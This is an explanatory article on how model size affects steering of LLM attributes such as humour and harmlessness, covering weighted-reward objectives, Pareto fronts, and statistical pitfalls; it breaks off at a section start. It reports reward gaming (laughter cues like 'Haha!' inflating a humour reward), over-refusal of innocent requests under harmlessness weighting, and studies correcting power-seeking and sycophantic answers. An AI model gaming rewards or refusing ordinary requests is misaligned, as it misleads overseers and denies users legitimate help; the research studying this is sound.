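# How model size affects the steering of different text attributes in language models

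## What does it mean to steer a text attribute, and which models can grow?

Steering a language model means controlling a measurable property, or attribute, of the text it writes, such as how helpful, harmless, humorous, formal or long a reply is. Researchers can train the model on scores from a second model, use those scores to guide it while it writes, or ask for what they want in the prompt. Both the language model and the scoring model come in many sizes, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones cost more to train and run. So it matters whether making either model larger improves control, and whether it helps as much with humour as with harmlessness.

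Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, use the request "Help me to lower my taxes" to show how attributes conflict. A model steered almost wholly towards helpfulness might suggest tax evasion, which lowers the bill but is illegal. A model steered towards harmlessness might suggest moving to a country with a lower tax rate, which is legal but unrealistic for most people. To extend their example, a model steered towards humour might recommend marrying an accountant and claiming the wedding as a business expense.

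The model that writes these replies is called the policy. A separate reward model reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a numerical score, either for one attribute or for overall quality. Preference weights sum to one and set how much each attribute counts, based on what the user wants. With invented scores for the three tax replies, changing only the weights can change which one ranks first.

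| Reply | Scores (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Weighted sum at 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weighted sum at 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Weighted sum at 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade tax | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Move abroad | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Marry an accountant | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The obvious good answer, a clear list of lawful deductions, is missing from the table. If it scored 0.85, 0.9 and 0.1, it would rank first under both the helpful weighting (0.78) and the harmless one (about 0.82). How sharply two attributes conflict therefore depends partly on what the policy can write, which is one reason to expect the policy's size to matter.

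Something similar happens in real output. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked their policy how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, it advised against the idea and listed the risks. With the weights swapped, it refused and added that the person could face a fine or prison. A policy trained by another method gave tips for a fake résumé when helpfulness had the 0.8 weight.

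Most reward models learn from comparisons, though some, including the common humour scorer, are classifiers. People read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts their choice. Equal scores mean even odds, and a difference of one means a 73% chance that people pick the higher-scoring reply. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and reward models trained on different data don't share a scale. Researchers therefore have to rescale the scores before weighting them. Gupta and colleagues map each reward roughly onto the range from 0 to 1, while Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, give each one a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The effect of a weight of 0.5 on humour depends on which method the experimenter used.

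### The weighted-reward objective

Nearly all of this work starts from the same objective, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out in its standard form. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from a dataset, y is π's reply, each r is the score from one reward model, each w is its preference weight, and π₀ is the policy before steering. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a reply to π₀'s, taken over the replies that π writes. A reply that has become twice as likely contributes about 0.69 to that average, and the divergence is zero if nothing has changed.

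The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial for keeping replies diverse and for avoiding over-optimisation, in which training pushes the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving. Their paper also gives the exact solution, which is worth having in view because it shows what steering can and cannot do:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β )

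The ideal steered policy takes the replies that the starting policy already writes and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows with its weighted score. If β is 0.1 and one reply scores 0.5 above another, steering multiplies the odds of the better reply over the worse one by e⁵, or about 148. That can make the better reply common if the starting policy wrote it one time in fifty, but it stays rare if the starting policy wrote it one time in ten million. Real training only approximates this solution, but the replies that the starting policy already writes still limit every method that keeps the penalty.

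### Ways of steering

The direct method is reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The policy writes replies, the reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The drawback is that every new set of weights needs a new training run. Yang and colleagues counted 1,477 GPU hours to cover five weightings of two rewards on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies, which in theory reaches the same optimum. They report using a third of the compute, but they too train one policy per weighting. Gupta and colleagues train a single policy for all weightings by drawing random weights for each training prompt and writing them in front of it. The policy produces two replies, the reward models score both, and training favours the one with the higher weighted sum.

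Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy per attribute, all from the same starting point, and then average the parameters. For a user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% humour, each parameter of the combined policy is 0.7 times its value in the helpful policy plus 0.3 times its value in the humorous one. As far as anyone can tell, this works despite the network's non-linearity because brief training from a shared start leaves the two sets of parameters close together. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the averaged policies took 623 GPU hours, but policies trained on the weighted sum consistently outperformed them.

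Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt. Yang and colleagues score every reply in a dataset on each attribute, write those scores beside the question in the prompt, and train the policy by ordinary imitation to produce the matching reply. Users can then request the scores they want. To convert preference weights into requested scores for N attributes, the method gives any attribute with a weight of at least 1/N the highest score seen in training, and gives one with a smaller weight w the fraction N·w of the range. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become requests for the top of the range, 90% of the way up and 30% of the way up. Because the dataset contains few replies that are good on several attributes at once, they then use the policy to generate 20,000 more, aimed near the best achievable combinations, and discard those that miss a quality threshold on every attribute. The procedure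 took at most 153 GPU hours. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method called SteerLM, in which the prompt contains ratings from 0 to 4 for qualities such as correctness, complexity and verbosity.

Guided decoding uses the reward model while the policy generates text, without changing the policy's parameters. The simplest version, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline, is best-of-n, which samples n replies, scores each with the weighted reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. Finer-grained versions intervene while the policy generates a single reply. All of them shift computation from training to use, because every request requires extra samples or scoring.

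In plain prompting, the user writes an instruction such as "answer in two sentences" or "make it funny", and the policy uses its existing ability to follow instructions. Rewards-in-Context also puts the request in the prompt, but its policy has been specially trained to connect a number with a level of an attribute, whereas plain prompting relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. Plain prompting uses no reward model during steering, so if a larger system follows such requests better, a larger steering reward model cannot be the reason.

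### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

Since attributes conflict, researchers compare whole sets of outcomes. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so from any point on it, raising one attribute means lowering another. To draw a Pareto front, Gupta and colleagues ran their policy at eleven weightings of two attributes, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other, and plotted the average scores at each.

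Rame and colleagues note that nobody knows the true front for a real task, because better data, a better algorithm or a better starting model could push it outwards. A measured front is specific to the training procedure that produced it, so they hold everything else constant when they compare two methods. Comparing two model sizes requires the same care.

Hypervolume summarises a front as a single number, the area of attribute scores it dominates relative to a fixed reference point (or the volume, with three or more attributes). Suppose a policy can reach 0.8 on helpfulness with 0.3 on humour, or 0.5 on helpfulness with 0.6 on humour, and the reference point is (0, 0). These outcomes dominate rectangles with areas of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Their overlap, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, should be counted only once, so the hypervolume is 0.24 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.39. Mukherjee and colleagues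 use this formula as a training objective because enlarging the area pushes policies outwards and shrinking the overlap pushes them apart.

A policy that gives the same kind of reply whatever the weights, always scoring 0.65 and 0.6, also has a hypervolume of 0.39, even though nobody could steer it. Hypervolume also doesn't show which attribute improved. Raising humour by 0.1 at both points of the example increases the area to 0.47, while raising helpfulness by 0.1 instead increases it to 0.45. A larger policy with a larger hypervolume may have gained on either attribute or both, so finding out whether humour gains more than harmlessness requires the separate scores. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Measured from (0.2, 0.2), the original pair covers only 0.15. Rame and colleagues instead report the area between the front and an ideal point, so a lower number is better in their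 tables of results.

Papers also differ in what each plotted point represents. Yang and colleagues plot one point per weighting, averaged over 2,000 test prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues sort 200 prompts into clusters and plot one point for each combination of policy and cluster, so some of the spread in their fronts comes from differences between prompts and would be there even if the steering had no effect.

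### Three models, three sizes

"A larger model" can refer to the policy, the reward model that steers it, or the model that scores the result. Papers that vary the sizes of these models do so separately, and some papers don't vary them at all.

| Study | Policy | Model that steers | What scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Public reward models | The same reward models |
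| Mukherjee and colleagues | OPT, 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters | Public reward models, some built on GPT-2 large | The same reward models |
| Gupta and colleagues | PaLM 2 XXS and XS | PaLM 2 XS reward models | The same reward models; also Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for XS policies only |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 13-billion-parameter attribute predictor | GPT-4, benchmarks and fixed formulas |

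Two of these studies vary the size of the policy while keeping the reward models fixed. Wang and colleagues did try a 70-billion-parameter model for steering, but in early trials it helped little and used much more compute.

When the reward model that steered the policy also grades it, a rising score may mean that the text is better or that the policy has learned to produce what the reward model overrates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own fronts and use Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much larger model that played no part in the training, as a second judge. Its judgments and the fronts both ranked the same method best. But it judged only replies from the larger of their two policies, so it provides no independent check on the effect of policy size.

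A weak scorer can also understate the effect of size. If a bigger policy writes subtler jokes and the humour scorer cannot distinguish them from flat ones, the measured gain from size is zero. Length avoids this problem entirely because a character count needs no model. Reading level avoids it almost entirely, since Wang and colleagues compute it with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to follow the text. Size can affect the steering of these two attributes only through the policy and the reward model.

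### Four meanings of "more steerable"

Steerability is how closely the output's attributes match those requested, across the whole range of requests. Papers often use the word in a narrower sense, and a larger model could improve in one sense but not in another.

In one sense, better steering means a higher attainable score, such as how funny the policy gets when the weight on humour is set to one. Gupta and colleagues got the highest individual scores of any method they tested by training a separate specialist for each attribute and averaging the parameters. But this method gave a worse trade-off at intermediate weights than their single policy, because each specialist did badly on the attribute it had never trained on.

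A wider range differs from a higher score because it depends on the bottom of the scale as much as the top. A policy whose every reply is harmless has an excellent harmlessness score but no range. Wang and colleagues report that, for one policy, turning up the verbosity rating lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters, while turning up complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. Characters and school grades are not comparable units, so this does not prove that complexity is harder to steer, but a user would certainly notice the change in length and might well miss the change in reading level.

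Steering also depends on how well the output matches the user's request. At a minimum, the scores a policy obtains should rise with the scores requested, as Yang and colleagues found with theirs. A policy that covers a wide range of scores may still fail to do this. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues drew most of their training weights from the extremes, nearly all helpfulness or nearly all harmlessness. The resulting policy could produce either extreme but nothing in between, so a user asking for an even balance would not have got one. On a summarisation task, when training weights clustered near the middle, the policy gave much the same summary whatever the request. In both cases, choosing better training weights fixed the problem without changing the size of any model.

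Finally, a more steerable model may have fewer side effects, meaning changes in attributes the user did not ask to change. Side effects are common. Yang and colleagues trained policies on one reward at a time, for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and each tended to excel on its own attribute and fall behind on the others. In their summarisation experiments, imitating the summaries people preferred raised preference scores but made the model's summaries less faithful to the original posts. A loss of general ability, such as in mathematics, is also a side effect, though researchers usually track it separately as the alignment tax. Side effects are the easiest of the four to miss, because an experiment that scores only the steered attribute cannot detect them. For example, a policy that became funnier by being crueller would look like a success unless someone also measured harmlessness.

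## Why might humour be harder to steer than harmlessness?

Humour could be hard to steer because the starting policy seldom writes anything funny, because the reward model can't distinguish funny text from unfunny text, or because being funny makes the text too much worse on other attributes. A larger policy might write more jokes and a larger reward model might recognise them better, but a conflict between joking and explaining tax law might remain even if both models were larger. The cause therefore affects which model, if either, is worth enlarging.

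### How often the starting policy is already funny

To see what the ideal solution's factor, exp(weighted reward / β), does to a whole attribute, take one prompt and sort every possible reply into funny and unfunny. Suppose all the funny replies earn the same weighted reward, and that it exceeds the weighted reward of every unfunny reply by the same amount, Δ. Each funny reply then gains a factor of exp(Δ/β) over each unfunny one, so for the two groups as a whole

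odds of a funny reply after steering = odds before steering × exp(Δ/β)

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Steering adds Δ/β to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they started. If Δ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 3 and the odds rise about twentyfold.

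| Starting rate | Odds before | Odds after | Steered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 98.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 181 | 99.4% |

Suppose a small policy jokes in 1% of replies and is harmless in 80%, while a larger one jokes in 5% and is harmless in 90%. Before steering, the larger policy leads by four points on humour and ten on harmlessness. After both are steered identically, it leads by more than 34 points on humour but by less than one on harmlessness, because harmlessness had almost no room left to improve.

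Rarity no longer produces this effect when jokes are extremely rare. If the smaller policy joked 0.01% of the time and the larger one 0.05%, the same steering would raise those rates to 0.2% and 1%, and few users would notice jokes at either rate.

The calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum, whereas real training stops after a limited number of steps. It also assumes an equal reward gap, but in practice some jokes score higher than others. Because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores, a policy that writes a few excellent jokes could gain more than its starting rate suggests. The formula also applies to one prompt at a time. A policy that jokes in 5% of replies overall might joke in half its replies to a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. The same shift would then raise the joke rate to 95% on those prompts and leave it at zero on the others,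 for an average of 9.5% instead of 51%.

There is some evidence that the starting policy matters this much. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, tried to reproduce the single-policy method of Gupta and colleagues on Llama 2 7B. The fronts stayed collapsed, and further training moved them slightly outwards without spreading them. Lee and colleagues suggest that how far a front spreads depends mainly on how steerable the starting policy is. If the two replies that the method compares are equally unfunny, no weight on humour can change which one wins. Gupta and colleagues used a larger policy, but they also trained for longer and updated all the parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

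*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests a steering method that combines specialist sets of added parameters. On one set of prompts, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmlessness score from 0.85 to 2.25 (a gain of 1.40) and its humour score from −0.83 to 2.03 (a gain of 2.86). Each reward model has its own scale, so these figures don't show that humour is rarer than harmlessness or that it gained more. They do show that steering can raise humour considerably, as this reward model scores it.

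Even a policy that jokes readily may have few jokes. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting, which found that over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25. Steering such a policy towards humour would mostly make it repeat those 25 more often. Training in humour can help, as can a larger policy. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ran a joke-writing tournament among nine models, and a seven-billion-parameter model with special training in humour performed as well as far larger systems.

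### What the humour score measures

Much of this literature measures humour with one small classifier, *humor-no-humor* (mohameddhiab, 2023), which is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mukherjee and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all use it. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a compact text-reading model with about 66 million parameters, trained to separate jokes from other text. Its Hugging Face page lists an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are jokes with the share of jokes that are flagged. The listed training steps imply about 27,000 training texts. The page has only "More information needed" on what those texts were and what the classifier is suitable for.

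Li and colleagues put the accuracy of the usual helpfulness and harmlessness reward models at nearly 0.8. The humour classifier's higher accuracy doesn't show that humour is the easiest of the three to recognise, because telling a joke from a non-joke is much simpler than predicting which of two sensible replies a person will prefer.

It is hard to predict how funny a joke is. The *humor bert large* model on Hugging Face learned from 339,499 Reddit jokes, but its predictions reached a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the jokes' actual scores (1 would be a perfect ordering). Its author got similar results with four architectures of different sizes and attributes the limit to the data. The target is the logarithm of a joke's upvotes (iamahmadyasin, *humor-roberta-base*). Upvotes presumably also depend on when the joke was posted and who saw it, so no scorer could predict them perfectly from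 the text.

Lee and colleagues say that the joke classifier favours brief, casual assistant replies over long expository ones. They describe the objective this way but give no figure for the strength of the preference. They also wrote the preference into their prompts, where the definition of humour instructs the policy to "keep it brief and casual" and to ask quick clarifying questions or add playful asides. Under this objective, a policy asked to "Help me to lower my taxes" might score fairly well by replying "Sure, which ones?"

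If this description is right, the argument from rarity largely fails for humour as these papers measure it, because small policies can also write short, casual replies. If a larger policy gained more on the humour score than on harmlessness, the gain could come from changes in tone and length, without any improvement in wit.

Scoring errors also do more damage when the attribute is rare. Suppose a scorer gives the humour bonus to 90% of funny replies and, by mistake, to 10% of unfunny ones. With the same starting rate of 5% and the same bonus, worth a shift of 3, steering produces funny replies about 25% of the time, compared with 51% without scoring errors. Because 77% of replies earn the bonus, the scores greatly overstate how funny the policy is. For harmlessness, which starts at 80%, the same error rates reduce the steered rate only from 98.8% to 96%.

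Some researchers use a large language model as the judge instead. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) instructs its judge to act as the head writer of a late-night show and score humour from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether the joke is fresh, the punchline is well timed and humour suits the occasion, and the instructions give a funeral eulogy as an example of where it doesn't. Unrequested "Dad jokes" should score 3 to 5. A short, friendly question that scores highly with the classifier might score very low with this judge, so a reported gain in humour can mean different things in different papers.

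Ajayi and Mitra tested several of these judges and concluded that none reliably evaluates humour by default. When the judges gave absolute scores, the scores clustered and the rankings collapsed. When they compared jokes in pairs, some favoured jokes from their own model family or the longer joke. Ajayi and Mitra addressed this by having the judge compare two jokes on the same prompt and identify the comic mechanism in each before choosing. Two judges from different families then produced nearly the same ranking of the nine models, differing on about two of the 36 possible pairs. In the human study, people agreed with the judge about as often as with each other on pairs where both jokes were funny. These results are encouraging for ranking models, but they don't test what happens when a policy is trained against the judge.

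### Training a policy to get laughs

Larson tried to build a humour reward that a policy couldn't easily cheat. In the training environment, the policy chats with a partner model about an office chore such as sorting a supply closet. The partner teases, jokes or complains on a schedule, and the policy has to reply naturally in a sentence or two, with no instruction to be funny.

One candidate reward was meant to detect surprise that made sense. It predicted an ordinary continuation of the conversation and one with a twist, then used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to check that the reply was far from the ordinary version and closer to the twist. When Larson tested it, it accepted 13 of 50 real replies whose words had been shuffled and 12 of 50 witty ones. A fluency check separated the shuffled text from the real text perfectly, but a later reward that combined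 the two checks also rejected some witty replies and failed further validation. Larson used neither version for training.

The reward that Larson did adopt uses a third model as the audience. This model continues the conversation, and the policy's reward is higher when the continuation is more likely to begin with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the policy's message raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by nearly 600. The policy's score also rose when the partner, rather than the policy, wrote the laughter.

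Larson's countermeasure deletes laughter from both speakers' messages in the copy that the audience model reads. Larson tested this filter by inserting cues by hand. For eight of them, including "lol" and "Haha!", it brought the advantage close to zero. It missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still raised the log-probability by 4.4 to 5.6, and it only partly blocked "(laughs)". The trained policy showed no sign of exploiting these gaps, and the four missed cues remained rare in its replies.

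Larson then trained one policy in three successive runs. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, roughly 3.3 billion of them active at a time. In the second run, the humour component carried 60% of the main reward weights, but its score rose by only 0.0032. When Larson rescored the same conversations with the laughter removed, the rise was 0.0001. It therefore seems unlikely that the result was weak because humour had too little weight.

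The third run used the corrected audience scorer from the start. A combined score, which also reflects staying on topic and avoiding repetition, rose by 0.0903, and the number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The humour component rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had registered before training. Two repeat evaluations on fresh conversations gave 0.0148 and 0.0086. On this component's scale, 0.0092 corresponds to roughly 0.17 in log-probability per message, whereas a single "Haha!" had added 6.36 on the unprotected scorer.

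So the policy became tidier and more relevant, but not much funnier to its audience. The experiment used one policy size and no human ratings, so we can't tell whether a larger policy would have done better or whether people would have laughed. The results suggest that the reward gap, Δ, can become small once the easy cues are gone. The log-odds shift is then small too, and raising the policy's starting rate of jokes would help less than we would expect from the table.

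### How far humour conflicts with other attributes

Conflict between attributes also reduces the shift. If a funny reply gains 0.3 in weighted humour reward but loses 0.15 in weighted helpfulness, the net gap is 0.15. With β at 0.1, the shift falls from 3 to 1.5, and a policy that starts with 5% funny replies reaches 19% instead of 51%.

Lee and colleagues measured the conflict between attributes on replies from a policy they had not yet optimised for any of them. They counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of replies in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked 26% of pairs in the same order in both of their assistant datasets, while the helpfulness and humour models did so for 36% in one and 38% in the other. Helpfulness therefore conflicted more with harmlessness than with humour, which is the opposite of what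 we'd expect if conflict made humour harder to steer.

Their training results complicate this. When most training weights were close to an even balance, the policy performed well on harmlessness and helpfulness, but its front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. When discussing another experiment, they also describe humour and helpfulness as the more conflicting pair. Both findings can be true, because the agreement figures cover only replies the policy generated before reward training, while the front depends on the replies the policy can learn to produce.

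Part of the conflict between helpfulness and humour may be due to length. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) found signs that the helpfulness reward rises with the length of the reply, in line with earlier evidence that reward models favour long answers. The humour classifier apparently favours short ones. A larger policy might learn to be helpful and funny at once, but it still could not make the same reply both longer and shorter.

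### Is harmlessness really easy?

Harmlessness also has a shortcut, which is to refuse to answer. The same stock refusal suits almost any prompt, so a policy can produce it without understanding much of the question. Lee and colleagues asked one of their policies which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it couldn't answer. With equal weights, it listed some animals and advised checking the local laws and getting a licence.

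Rewarding every refusal also makes the model refuse more innocent requests. By the odds formula, if a policy refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 5% of innocent ones, a bonus that shifts the log-odds of refusal by 3 raises those rates to 98.8% and 51%. To avoid this, the reward model has to distinguish prompts that may look similar, favouring refusal when someone asks how to kill a neighbour and penalising it when someone asks how to kill a Python process.

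When Lee and colleagues put most of the weight on harmlessness, policies trained on one common dataset refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model not used in training gave them low ones. The problem didn't arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, because refusing was the right response. An experiment that uses only harmful prompts can therefore make harmlessness look easier than it is, because it doesn't test whether the model still answers innocent questions.

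Li and colleagues tested several methods on four tasks at once: helpful answers, safe refusals, summaries and mathematics. One method used a single router, a small component that selects which specialist parameters to use, and trained it with equal weight on all four tasks. This method did well on summaries and mathematics but poorly on a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with ones that only seem harmful. Li and colleagues' own system, which included a router trained to balance helpful answers and safe refusals, did better with the same base model.

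## How can one tell whether a hard attribute really gains more from size?

The claim that humour gains more from size than harmlessness compares two gains. The size-by-attribute interaction is the difference between them:

interaction = (humour, large − humour, small) − (harmlessness, large − harmlessness, small)

Comparing how much two attributes gain from size takes at least four scores, one for each attribute at each of two model sizes. Scores at more sizes show whether the gap keeps widening. All the scores must come from the same training method, data and scorers. If one paper reports results for steering humour at several sizes and another reports results for steering harmlessness with a different setup, we can't subtract one gain from the other.

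Suppose a small policy writes harmless replies 90% of the time when steered towards harmlessness, and a large one 96%. When steered towards humour, the small policy writes funny replies 30% of the time and the large one 50%.

| Scale | Harmlessness gain | Humour gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6 | 20 | Humour |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.85 | Harmlessness, slightly |
| Share of failures removed | 60% | 29% | Harmlessness, by far |

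The odds of a harmless reply rise from 9 to 24, a factor of 2.67, and the odds of a funny one rise from 0.43 to 1, a factor of 2.33. The log-odds gains are the logarithms of those factors. For the last row, harmful replies fall from 10% to 4% and unfunny ones from 70% to 50%.

### Why the scale changes the answer

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre trip. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal in speed but not in time, and both measures are valid.

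Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order removes it, an idea from Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). Only interactions whose plotted lines cross are certain to remain under every such rescaling. They found 66 significant interactions in one year of a psychology journal and classed four as not removable.

Gains in different text attributes are harder to compare, because attributes such as humour and harmlessness usually have different scorers, and a researcher could rescale each scorer separately. Only a difference in direction, such as humour rising with size while harmlessness falls, would remain after any such rescaling. If both rise, which one rises more depends on the units.

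In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured the training compute needed to correct several faults in Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The faults included choosing false answers and choosing risky answers, such as power-seeking ones, to questions about the model's own inclinations. With fixed targets, such as at most 10% false answers, the fitted trends imply that a model ten times larger needs about 1.2 times the compute to correct false answers and 3.0 times to correct risky ones.

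The larger models, however, started closer to the target. Before training, the false-answer rate fell from 53% at the smallest size to 12% at the largest, which was already near the target. When Canale instead measured the compute each model needed to halve its own starting rate, the multipliers became about 3.7 for false answers and 2.8 for risky ones, which reverses their order. The uncertainty is wide enough that the new order could be due to chance, but changing the measure tripled the multiplier for false answers without any new training runs.

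### Which scale suits which question

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes conceptual interactions, where one influence really changes the effect of another, from mechanical ones. Mechanical interactions arise because a probability can't go above 100%, so anything that brings it near that limit leaves less room for other influences to raise it. Simonsohn advises including the mechanical part when asking how often something will happen, and using log-odds when asking about the underlying process.

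A company that wants to know whether a larger policy will make its chatbot noticeably funnier should use percentage points. Its users would see 20 more funny replies in every 100, whereas they could see at most 10 more harmless ones. A company that bears the consequences of each harmful reply may care more about the share of failures removed, since a million replies would contain 40,000 harmful ones instead of 100,000.

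Log-odds are a good measure for testing whether steering itself works better at larger sizes, because ideal steering shifts them by the same amount from any starting rate. The test also requires each policy's rate before steering, because the larger policy may already be funnier.

Turning graded scores into yes-or-no rates also requires choosing a cutoff. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argues that abilities can seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of researchers' choice of metric. That choice can also produce an apparent interaction between size and attribute where none exists. Suppose three policies of increasing size average 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 on both humour and harmlessness, with individual replies normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. We count a reply as funny if it scores at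 least 8 and as harmless if it scores at least 4.

| Policy | Average score on both | Funny replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0.1% | 84.1% |
| Medium | 6 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Large | 7 | 15.9% | 99.9% |

Harmlessness gains about 11 points more than humour from small to medium, and humour makes up roughly that difference from medium to large. The average scores rise equally throughout.

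Graded scores don't always smooth out a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that a tipping point on two exam benchmarks remained under continuous metrics, so a sudden gain in humour could be real. An average can also hide changes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes multiple-choice tasks where performance on easy and hard questions changes in opposite directions as models grow, and the changes offset each other. A flat humour score might combine better jokes on some prompts with worse ones on others.

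Converting scores to log-odds doesn't correct the distortion when they have hit the ceiling. In simulated ratings, *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* found that the difference between two groups shrank towards zero near either end of the scale, with or without the conversion, and that the confidence interval narrowed too. An experimenter could therefore report, with misleading precision, that harmlessness gained nothing from size.

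### How large the sampling error is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. A rate p measured on n independent outputs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The interaction combines four independent rates, so its variance is the sum of theirs. With 500 outputs for each combination of size and attribute, the standard error in the worked example is

√( (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 500 ) ≈ 0.034

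The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.7 points, so the 14-point interaction could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 21 points. In log-odds, harmlessness leads by 0.13 with a margin of 0.59, so there is no evidence of a difference. On the third scale, harmful replies fall to 0.40 of their former rate and unfunny ones to 0.71. The first ratio is 0.56 times the second, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.94, which excludes 1, so harmlessness leads significantly. The same 2,000 outputs could therefore support a significant result in either direction, depending on the scale.

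Giving both policies the same prompts reduces the margin of error, because some prompts are easier for any policy to joke about. If the two sizes' scores correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the margin falls from 6.7 points to 4.8. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers this kind of analysis for more than two models.

Collecting many replies to each prompt can make the stated margin far too small. Suppose the 500 outputs are ten replies to each of 50 prompts, and all ten replies to a prompt succeed or fail together. The sample then has only 50 independent observations, and the margin is 21 points. The effect is usually smaller, but on one reading benchmark Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing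 that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the 6.7-point margin, the true margin would be 11 to 17 points.

These margins leave out variation between training runs. If results from repeat runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin with one run per combination rises from 6.7 to 13.5 points, and more outputs could not bring it below 11.8. Three runs per combination, with 500 outputs from each run, would reduce it to 7.8.

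Variation between training runs can also depend on size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised some of its final layers in 80 ways, and trained each copy on the same data. On a multiple-choice exam, the copies split into two groups: one scored near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around the guessing level or better. If only one copy of each size had been trained, the gain from size could have looked large or negligible, depending on which small copy it was.

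Canale found the same problem at the largest model size, 72 billion parameters. The only run planned there for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user's stated view, hovered around its target and settled only at the last dose of training. This made it seem that sycophancy had suddenly become harder to correct. But two further runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

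### What else can differ between sizes

Even a precise estimate of the interaction can be wrong if the policies differ in more than size. A bias that adds equally to both attributes' gains, on the scale used, cancels out, so the following confounds matter most when they affect one attribute more than the other.

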